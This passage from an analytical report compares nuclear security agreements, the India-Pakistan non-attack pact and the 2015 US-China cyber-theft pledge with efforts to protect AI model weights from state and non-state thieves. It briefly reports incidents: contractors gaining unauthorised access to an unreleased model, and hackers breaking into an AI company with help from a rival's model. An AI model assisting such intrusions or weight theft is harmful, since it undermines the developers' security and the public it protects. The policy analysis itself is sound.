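If American or Israeli troops seized the uranium in a wartime raid, the treaties' exceptions for armed forces would cover them. Iran would have lost more weapons-usable material than has been taken in any recorded theft, and the counterterrorism treaties would be of little help in getting it back. The raiders would presumably count what they took, but other governments would have to rely on that count unless the IAEA could check it. They also could not be sure how many cylinders remained in Iran.

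### The rules that still applied

Nuclear security agreements leave out governments, but a government's attack can still be unlawful under other rules, most of which were written without nuclear plants in mind.

| Rule | Zaporizhzhia | Iran's enrichment plants |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter: no use of force except in self-defence or with Security Council approval | Russia claimed self-defence; the General Assembly condemned the invasion as a breach of the Charter | Israel and the United States claimed self-defence; Iran and many other governments called the strikes unlawful |
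| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, Article 56 | Binds Russia and Ukraine, and protects nuclear power stations | Not binding as a treaty on Iran, Israel or the United States, and does not cover enrichment plants |
| General laws of war: attack only military targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians | Apply | Apply |
| Law of occupation | Russia may administer the station but does not become its owner | Not relevant to bombing from the air |
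| IAEA General Conference resolutions against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities | Apply, but not legally binding | Apply if the facilities are peaceful, which the attackers disputed; not legally binding |

Article 56, the only one of these treaty rules that mentions nuclear plants, forbids attacks on them that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, even if the plant is a military target. The protection ends if the plant gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The article does not forbid an army to occupy a plant.

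The IAEA resolutions go back to Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter but imposed no penalty. In 1982 the IAEA's members tried to penalize Israel by rejecting its delegation's credentials at the General Conference, and the United States walked out and suspended its participation in the agency for several months. Later resolutions, in 1985 and 1990, declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the Charter and international law. Grossi cited them on the first day of the Israeli strikes in 2025 and said that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked".

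The law is therefore stricter than the exclusion suggests, but no body can enforce it in these two cases. Only the Security Council can order a state to stop an attack and back the order with force or sanctions, and Russia and the United States can each veto such an order.

### Disputes that blocked agreed texts

The wars have also made it harder for governments to agree on nuclear security as a whole. The first test came within a month of the seizure of Zaporizhzhia, when parties to the amended physical protection convention met in Vienna for their first review conference. They had to judge whether the treaty was still adequate "in the light of the then prevailing situation". They concluded that it was, and did not change the clause on armed forces.

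The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that August failed to adopt a final document. The draft expressed grave concern about military activity near Ukraine's nuclear plants and stressed that Ukrainian authorities should control them. Only Russia rejected it, but the conference works by consensus, so the whole document was dropped, including the parts unrelated to Ukraine.

In May 2024 the IAEA's fourth ministerial conference on nuclear security became the first to end without a joint declaration. The presiding countries, Australia and Kazakhstan, issued a statement in their own names instead. Diplomats blamed Iran, which was reported to want stronger wording about attacks on nuclear facilities. The negotiations were private, so it is hard to be sure how much that wording mattered compared with Iran's other disputes with the agency. The practical loss was probably small, since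 the declaration would not have been binding, but until then even rivals had been able to agree on statements about terrorists.

After the strikes, Iran proposed a General Conference resolution in September 2025 that would have prohibited attacks on nuclear facilities. China co-sponsored it, as did Russia, whose troops were occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The United States, which had condemned Russia over Zaporizhzhia, lobbied against the resolution, and diplomats reported that American officials had raised the possibility of cutting funds to the agency. Iran withdrew the draft before a vote.

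## Pledges between rivals not to attack or steal

The IAEA's members have never agreed on a binding ban on attacking nuclear facilities, but India and Pakistan have had one between themselves since 1991. In 2015, the presidents of the United States and China pledged that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Both pledges apply directly to state adversaries, which the nuclear security treaties mostly avoid addressing. India and Pakistan appear to have kept theirs. The evidence on whether China kept the 2015 pledge is much less clear, mainly because outsiders can see an air strike more easily than a copied file.

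### The India–Pakistan agreement

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan's government feared that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) recounts that Pakistan received several intelligence reports of a planned Indian strike, possibly with Israeli help. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. India was also worried, because the United States was supplying Pakistan with F-16s that could reach Indian nuclear sites, according to *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024).

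In December 1985 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and the Pakistani president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Their officials then held three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a treaty. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts between the two sides, but India suspected the clause was a way to introduce inspections, which Pakistan had long proposed. Pakistan denied this and eventually dropped the clause. The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement on 31 December 1988.

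The agreement between India and Pakistan has only three articles, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces in full. Article I forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country. It also forbids encouraging or taking part in such an action, which would cover the joint Indian and Israeli raid that Pakistan feared. Article II requires each government to give the other the latitude and longitude of its nuclear installations every 1 January, and Article III deals with ratification.

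The India-Pakistan agreement does not exclude military sites. Its definition of an installation includes enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other site holding nuclear fuel or material "in any form", whatever the purpose. It has no exception for wartime or, unlike Article 56, for plants that support military operations. But the agreement covers damage and does not mention theft. If an Indian agent stole plutonium from a Pakistani plant without damaging anything, Pakistan would struggle to show a breach.

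Neither government can inspect the other's sites, and neither publishes its lists. Only the 1999 lists are publicly available, and they give positions in degrees and minutes without seconds, so each position could be off by about 1 km. Mehmood adds that the point given may only be the centre of a protected circle 2 to 5 km in radius. A site could therefore be anywhere within 3 to 6 km of the listed point, an area of up to about 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the governments gave the coordinates of a nearby town. An air force can use the lists to see roughly which areas to avoid, but they are little use for aiming a bomb.

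The lists may also be incomplete. In January 1992, a week after the first exchange, unnamed Pakistani officials told a reporter that India had left out important sites. Neither government confirmed this. Mehmood argues that omitting sites would not break the agreement, because Article II does not require a complete list. That is a generous reading, given how broadly Article I defines an installation. The ban itself covers "any" installation, so an unlisted site should still be protected, though the other side might not know it was there.

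### Whether it held

Mehmood found no verified case of India or Pakistan attacking, or planning to attack, the other's nuclear sites since 1988. That period includes the Kargil war of 1999 and the crisis of 2019, when Indian aircraft bombed a target near Balakot in Pakistan and threats of missile attacks followed. Mehmood acknowledges that war plans are secret, so outsiders can confirm only that no attack took place.

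The agreement did not always reassure the two governments. Early on 28 May 1998, the day Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons, its foreign ministry summoned the Indian high commissioner. Citing intelligence reports, it warned of the consequences of a joint Indian and Israeli strike. India replied that it stood by the agreement, and the United States concluded that an attack was unlikely. Pakistan did not trust the pledge in this serious crisis, but the pledge let India answer quickly.

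The fighting of May 2025 was a harder test. India and Pakistan hit each other's territory with drones and aircraft after an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir killed 26 civilians. India struck an air base at Sargodha, and rumours spread on social media that it had also hit the nearby Kirana Hills, where Pakistan reportedly stores nuclear material underground. An Indian air marshal denied it, saying "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." The IAEA said there had been no radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan, according to Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025). That doesn't rule out a strike, since a bomb could hit a tunnel entrance without releasing radiation. But NTI's *Risky Business* (2025) also reports that no nuclear facility was harmed.

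India had by then suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share, but it kept the nuclear agreement. On 1 January 2026 the two governments exchanged their lists simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad, for the 35th consecutive time, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). That September, after a Pakistani warship collided with an Indian one, India accused Pakistan of breaching a separate 1991 agreement on military exercises, as Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026) reports. Neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking the terms on site lists, which is some evidence that the terms are being kept, since India is willing to complain publicly when it thinks Pakistan has broken an agreement.

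It is less clear that the agreement caused the restraint. Neither country had bombed the other's nuclear sites before 1988 either. Toby Dalton, an American analyst, argues that the agreement is now mostly symbolic because each side's nuclear weapons deter the other. Mehmood replies that the two armed forces probably programme the listed areas into their weapons as off limits, and that commanders would need political approval to attack them. He also thinks both countries could relax their air defences around nuclear sites. Mehmood's claims are plausible, but those about weapons programming and political approval rest largely on presumption. I give more weight to the 1983 warning in Vienna, which shows that each side could already punish an attack in kind.

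The agreement's narrow scope probably helped it last, because a broader ban would have favoured India more clearly. India proposed extending the agreement to cities and economic targets in 1994 and again in 1998. Pakistan refused because it has weaker conventional forces and relies partly on the threat to such targets to deter an invasion. In 1994 it asked India to pull troops and long-range weapons back from its cities first, which India would not do.

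Mehmood proposes a further pledge not to launch disruptive cyberattacks on nuclear sites. The existing text arguably covers such attacks already, since it forbids "any action" meant to cause damage. Mehmood leaves open whether the two governments would tolerate hacking that only collects information. In 2015, the United States and China decided to allow most such hacking.

### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

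The American government had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing company secrets. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, published a report attributing years of such theft to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers, the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. By September 2015 newspapers were reporting that President Obama was preparing sanctions, and President Xi Jinping was due in Washington within days.

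On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The written version, which Conventus Law (2015) quotes, covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge was a political commitment with no inspectors or penalties.

The words about intent meant that the pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. A Chinese agency could still hack an American defence company for a fighter aircraft's design, provided the design was for the air force and not to help a Chinese manufacturer sell more planes. American agencies could go on hacking Chinese ministries. The limit suited the United States, whose spying Edward Snowden had exposed in 2013. Each president was promising not to do something he said his government did not do. Obama said his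 government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain", and Xi said China opposed the theft of commercial secrets (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

The word "knowingly" left another gap, concerning private hackers. Obama said Xi had told him that, with 1.3 billion people, he could not guarantee the behaviour of everyone on Chinese soil. Obama accepted this but expected both governments to act against private hackers when they learned of them. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how well each side answered requests for help with investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. These reviews covered cooperation between police forces, and a government could answer every request promptly while its own hackers kept working.

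### What happened to the hacking

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), published nine months after the pledge, has the best public numbers. The company studied 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 cases of these groups breaking into a network from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

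The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that the Chinese authorities might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. If they did, they had more control over the hackers than Xi's remark implied. But FireEye concluded that the pledge was only one of several influences, and others fit the timing better:

- **American pressure.** The charges against the five officers came in May 2014, just before the decline started.
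- **Publicity.** Reports had exposed the hackers' tools and targets, so some groups had to replace them. FireEye is not a neutral judge here, since it now owned Mandiant, whose report was among the best known.
- **Reform in China.** Xi was centralising the armed forces' cyber units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends. Some of the earlier theft may have been officers' sideline work.
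- **Better hiding.** Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) raised the possibility that the hackers had simply become harder to detect.
- **Other targets.** A researcher at the Russian firm Kaspersky saw a burst of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea from late 2015, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016). One group seemed to have dropped American energy companies for Russian government offices.

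FireEye could also count only the break-ins it learned of through its customers and investigations. Its count for the last months is probably too low, because victims often discover a break-in long after it starts. But a fall from 70 to fewer than five is hard to explain by late discovery alone, and FireEye's staff also reported that hackers were taking less data. Chinese hacking of American companies probably fell a great deal, but the pledge explains only a small part of the decline.

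Hacking also continued. Thirteen of the 72 groups that FireEye studied broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to steal it. Navigation software is useful to both an air force and a manufacturer, and FireEye said it could not tell whether such cases broke the pledge without seeing how the hackers used the data. It also doubted that the Chinese government directed all the groups to the same degree, because they included contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers as well as officials.

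By 2018 the American government's assessment was much harsher. A presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) found that China "conducts and supports" theft from the networks of American companies. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) said hacking appealed to China partly because it offered "plausible deniability". Later that year USTR said the theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

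These findings suggest that China broke the pledge, but they don't prove it. President Trump's administration made the March finding to justify tariffs, so it had a reason to put the case strongly. The memorandum said the theft served China's "military modernization" as well as its economy, and the pledge did not ban theft for military purposes. The United States may have kept better evidence secret, since publishing proof of a hack can reveal how its agencies detected it.

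### Which pledge weight theft would resemble

| | India–Pakistan agreement | US–Chinese pledge | Pledge not to steal model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a breach looks like | Damage at a fixed site | A copied file, perhaps unnoticed | A copied file, perhaps unnoticed |
| Likely culprits | Almost always the neighbouring state | Officials, contractors, criminals or volunteers | Any capable state, a gang, or an employee working for either |
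| Whether motive matters | No | Yes | Depends on the wording |
| How the victim can respond | Strike back at nuclear sites | Criminal charges, sanctions or tariffs | Probably the same as in 2015, or steal in return |

A pledge not to steal AI model weights would be much more like the 2015 US-China pledge against commercial cyber theft than the 1988 India-Pakistan agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. India would know within hours if Pakistan had bombed a reactor, but an AI company might never learn that someone had copied its model. If it did find out, it would still have to show that a government was responsible.

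Negotiators could remove one weakness of the 2015 wording by banning all theft of weights, so that nobody would have to prove the thief's motive. But intelligence agencies would give up a target they value, since a rival's model could show them what that rival's armed forces and hackers might be able to do. In 2015 neither government was willing to give up spying for security purposes.

If China and the United States kept the commercial limit, some breaches might be easier to spot than in 2015. If a Chinese or American company sold access to a stolen model, the original owner might recognise the model's behaviour, although further training could disguise it. The pledge would be nearly useless against secret government use, because an intelligence agency could run the same model on its own computers without revealing the theft.

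The incentives also differ from those of India and Pakistan, which both had reactors to lose and could have harmed their own people with fallout from an attack. Weight theft harms two rivals equally only if each has models that the other wants. A country whose companies are well behind has more to gain from stealing, so it would want something else in return for stopping, such as relief from the kind of sanctions threat China faced in 2015.

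The closer AI equivalent of the 1988 agreement would be a promise between governments not to bomb or sabotage each other's data centres. They could list the sites, as India and Pakistan do, and would usually notice an attack. But the promise would not cover theft, because a thief can copy the weights without damaging anything.

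## AI security rules that stop short of state thieves

Unless rival governments promise not to steal model weights, the companies that train the models have to keep foreign spies out, which they admit they can't yet do reliably. Company policies and the first AI security laws focus on criminals and other private attackers, much as the nuclear treaties do, but for different reasons. The companies leave out the most capable state attackers because stopping them is too hard or too expensive, and lawmakers mostly let each company choose which attackers to plan for.

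### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed public policy. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first published in 2023, ties the safeguards on a model to the harm the model could do. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the tier for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It requires filters and monitoring to stop customers from misusing the model, as well as security against theft.

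Anthropic described the limits of that security in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who string together "zero-day" flaws, which are weaknesses that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exclusion of state attackers depends on their skill as well as their employer, so ASL-3 may still be meant to stop government hackers who rely on ordinary phishing.

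Anthropic protects the weights with ten controls. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, the company limits how fast data can leave its systems, and staff with special privileges on its cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic removed its comments on the weaknesses of six controls from the public version and didn't say which six. Publishing the comments would help thieves, but without them outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

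Anthropic changed which insiders its policy excluded in May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Until then, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders of any kind, according to the version history on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026).

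Anthropic explained that its main worry about biological weapons was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters for everyone than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. That reasoning is reasonable if a thief keeps the file but weaker if the thief publishes it, because anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without safeguards. Past nuclear thefts are also a reason to take insiders seriously, since most of the people who stole the Russian navy's uranium were officers or contractors.

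### The industry recommendation that replaced fixed levels

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company still uses ASL-3 to describe its present safeguards, but it no longer defines future levels by lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

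Anthropic plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry on two kinds of model, those that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons and those that could automate the work of top research teams. That standard is roughly equal to SL4, the level at which RAND's scale begins to include state attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because if one careful developer stopped to improve its security, less careful ones would take the lead.

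Under the recommendation, developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", but those inside the regime would not have to be "treated as threats to each other's model weights". The nuclear treaties exclude state thieves unconditionally, whereas this exclusion would apply only to actors that had accepted the regime's rules.

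Anthropic stops at SL4 in a passage that also aims to keep out users backed by "top-tier states", whose best operations call for SL5 on RAND's scale. This is probably because the strongest remaining attackers would be weaker if the top states had joined the regime. Anthropic does not describe how anyone would confirm that a member state's spies had stopped trying, and the American and Chinese governments had no way to do that in 2015 either.

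Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the safeguards are good enough. An outside reviewer must examine the unredacted risk report if it covers models that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out a lot. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic selects them, with the approval of a trust it set up to oversee its mission. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its security works.

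### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research. It recommends SL4, which covers state attackers, only for models that could automate that research. Like Anthropic, Google presents these as recommendations for the whole field, and its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

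OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. For models with "High" capability, the framework calls for practices such as layered defences, restricted access and regular outside audits, but doesn't set a RAND level. OpenAI has not set a security standard for models with "Critical" capability, and it promises to halt development of any such model until it does. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether OpenAI intends its current security to stop a foreign intelligence service.

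### The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against theft. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

Each signatory must set a "security goal" that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must always cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. It must also cover any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. These could include foreign governments, and a company with a leading model would find it hard to argue that it does not expect them. But the company makes that judgment first, and the Code sets no minimum strength for the defence. The Code also exempts any model less capable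 than one the public can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by anyone inside or outside the company. It does not distinguish state attackers from others. Developers must do what they published, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company could comply with defences that would stop criminals but not intelligence services.

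Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and used it to analyse intercepted messages, the company would not have to report it, even if it knew about the theft. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June framework for legislation that any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights should count as a critical safety incident. This would significantly improve the reporting of espionage, since spies have good reason to avoid visible harm.

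| Rule | Who must be kept out | Who is left out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders; state attackers using new chains of zero-day flaws | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases |
| Anthropic's recommendation to the industry for the most dangerous models | The strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime | Members of the regime | Ideally governments or other third parties |
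| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Attackers up to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model | The top operations of the most capable states | Google |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | OpenAI, with outside security auditors |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and others the company expects | States, if the company does not expect them | The European Commission's AI Office |
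| California's SB 53 | Any unauthorised person, by methods the company chooses | Nobody by name | California's attorney general |

### How well companies protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper got the rating from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both companies protect themselves, agreed that neither is "even fully" at SL3. If so, both companies fall short of SL3, the level meant for private attackers, as well as the level meant for states.

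Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, because many of the controls that separate one level from the next can't be seen from outside. The rating also applies to each company as a whole, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out, and a company might guard its best model more closely than the rest. But Anthropic had already conceded in its August report that no frontier developer, including itself, could stop state attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters, which could not verify the story.

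The rating has apparently moved little in almost three years. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and previously worked on Anthropic's security team. His guess and RAND's reviews may not be strictly comparable. Meanwhile, the models have become much more valuable to thieves. Two days before the newspaper's story, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that recent unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and government communications.

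As of December 2025, no one had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading closed model. No one has shown that foreign intelligence services were involved in the leaks RAND counted, which were of models from Meta and Mistral. Press accounts of the December 2026 reviews contain warnings of theft but no reports that it had happened.

Later incidents show weaknesses in the security around the weights, though none is known to have involved weight theft. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at companies labelling its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap on the day of the tip and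 said that nobody had taken weights. Its reliance on an outsider to discover the misuse is worrying because the contractors were not professional spies.

In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Breaking into a company's network falls well short of copying its weights, but the case helps show how much a few skilled people can do without a government's resources.

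The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Ladish argued that most state hacking never becomes public, citing as evidence that most targets named in leaked NSA records do not appear in public reports of break-ins. A company that discovered a theft might also prefer to keep it secret, which SB 53 would usually allow.

Anthropic gave three reasons in the August report for expecting defence to get harder, according to rud.is. Developers are renting computing power from more providers, whose security varies. Attackers benefit from better AI faster than defenders can improve. As companies make it harder for outsiders to misuse a model or train an imitation on its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

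The second reason also makes it harder to separate state from non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026, argues that AI lets attackers work faster and on more targets "with fewer resources". If a gang with good AI tools can now do what took a hundred specialists when RAND set its levels, defences that RAND would have rated SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop gangs. A rule aimed only at non-state thieves would then have to require steadily stronger security to keep stopping them.

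### Why companies stop there

Security strong enough to stop a capable state would change how an AI company works. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that the measures Rosen lists include isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. Each of these measures slows research. Employees can't help improve a model they can't see or a method they can't read about, and an isolated network cuts researchers off from the software and online tools they normally use.

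Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that the number was rough. He also cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research might take up to five years. He thought commercial incentives would get companies to SL3 and perhaps a few of them to SL4. Beyond that, a company that spent heavily would fall behind rivals that did not, while everyone would share the main benefit, fewer dangerous models in the hands of hostile states. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, adds in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company may face no consequences for a theft if the public doesn't find out.

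American reactor owners could make a similar argument in the 1960s, when regulators excused them from designing plants to withstand attacks by an enemy state. But reactors could run for decades without anyone bombing them, and nobody stood to gain much by bombing one. Foreign intelligence services have an obvious and constant interest in leading AI models.

Anthropic's (2026) public list of safety goals, updated in October, includes a project to build a research environment under extreme security. In May the company delayed the first phase by four and a half months, to the end of September, because it wanted the same people to work on more ordinary improvements first. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

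By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under those conditions and run test workloads to see how much the conditions would reduce productivity. It has not published the results. It did not work on physical security to match, such as guards and locked rooms. It planned to start running some finished models in isolated environments soon. This is easier than isolating research because answering customers requires a much narrower range of actions than experimenting with a new model.

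Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and its policy recommends SL4 once they can. Its deadline for the broad round of ordinary security improvements is July 2027, only a few months later. The company says it expects to have met most of its goals by the time such systems arrive, but even meeting all of them would not necessarily bring it to SL4.

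In November, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as ready to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Six weeks is much shorter than RAND's five years, but it is a real sacrifice for a company whose competitors did not promise to wait as well.

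### The case that weights can be protected

Brundage, writing in early 2025, agreed with much of this. He thought companies were doing about as much as they believed they could afford, and that this would not stop sophisticated state attackers. He also rejected some traditional measures, such as requiring security clearances for everyone, which he thought would drive out the many foreign citizens on whom American AI companies depend.

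He disagreed with the conclusion that protection is hopeless or would cost more than it is worth. He proposed concentrating on the weights instead of trying to guard everything. An employee can remember a training method and explain it to a rival in a sentence or two, but nobody can memorise terabytes of weights. If all the routes out of a data centre together carried at most one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy even two terabytes, and the defender would have that long to notice.

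Few people need to handle the weights file, because customers and most researchers only need to send the model questions or adjust it through a controlled interface. Brundage imagined a data centre whose cables would carry only approved kinds of message. Several people would have to agree before weights left the building, and well-funded teams would repeatedly test its security by trying to break in. He pointed to the private keys used for secure email and online shopping, which their owners routinely protect from theft. The comparison is loose, because owners keep the most important keys offline and rarely use them, while a popular model has to answer customers all the time.

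The argument from file size is strong. It explains why Anthropic's ten controls include limits on outgoing data, and why protecting weights may cost far less than protecting every research secret. The main gap is in the technology, because Brundage relied partly on confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted while processing it so that not even the machine's operator can read it. He acknowledged that existing versions did not scale to full-size models and that nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers. His case is therefore that affordable protection is achievable if governments and companies pay for the research and share the results, which is compatible with RAND's doubts about how soon SL5 could exist.

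Brundage's comparison with nuclear weapons is less helpful. He pointed out that nobody has stolen one and that countries with better nuclear security have helped others, because almost no one benefits from loose weapons. That cooperation was aimed at terrorists. The United States refused to help China with electronic locks for its warheads, and it would have at least as much reason to hesitate to share technology that kept American spies away from Chinese models. Brundage's cost-sharing would work best among companies in the same country or in allied countries.

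### What governments do to defend the companies

The American government helps AI companies with security mostly by giving them information and advice. In October 2024, President Biden ordered agencies to give developers timely warnings about foreign spying. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats. It also called for a centre where companies and the government could share information about threats to AI. The NSA's AI security centre, set up in 2023, publishes guidance for companies.

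People close to the work do not think this is enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, told policymakers in *The AI Security Landscape* that existing partnerships and channels for sharing information needed strengthening. Rosen wants companies to get classified assessments of the threats against them, along with specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it.

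OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. OpenAI's recruits reportedly include people from the CIA. The head of Strider, a company that tracks state-sponsored espionage, told the press that foreign services now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. A former CIA officer can recognise a recruitment attempt or a planted job applicant, but can't bring the agency's current intelligence about who is planning one.

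None of these rules requires any public agency to stop a state that attacks an AI company. At a nuclear plant, at least on paper, the operator handles attackers up to the design basis threat and the government is responsible for anything stronger. AI companies have excluded the strongest attackers from the scope of their security, but no government has formally taken responsibility for stopping them. Closer official protection would also have drawbacks. The agencies with the most relevant skill are the ones that steal secrets from other countries, and they would normally expect the people they work with to hold clearances that many AI researchers cannot get.

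## The 2026 US–China talks on keeping AI models from non-state actors

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to start talking about AI risks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two governments would keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. He did not mention theft by either government from the other. Most of the nuclear treaties are limited in the same way. By December the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but the AI passages of the texts they published do not mention model weights.

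### The announcement in Beijing

On 14 May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a "protocol" for AI, mainly so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to AFP's *Bessent to CNBC*.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos in particular had caused the alarm. In April Anthropic had announced that the model could find previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it publicly. Lawder, who covered the interview for Reuters, wrote that government officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. Outside contractors had already used a version of the model without permission.

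Bessent did not say whether by "get a hold of" he meant stealing a model's weights or misusing the kind of access that customers buy. Lawder's paraphrase, that the protocol would keep non-state actors from "exploiting" the models, suggests misuse.

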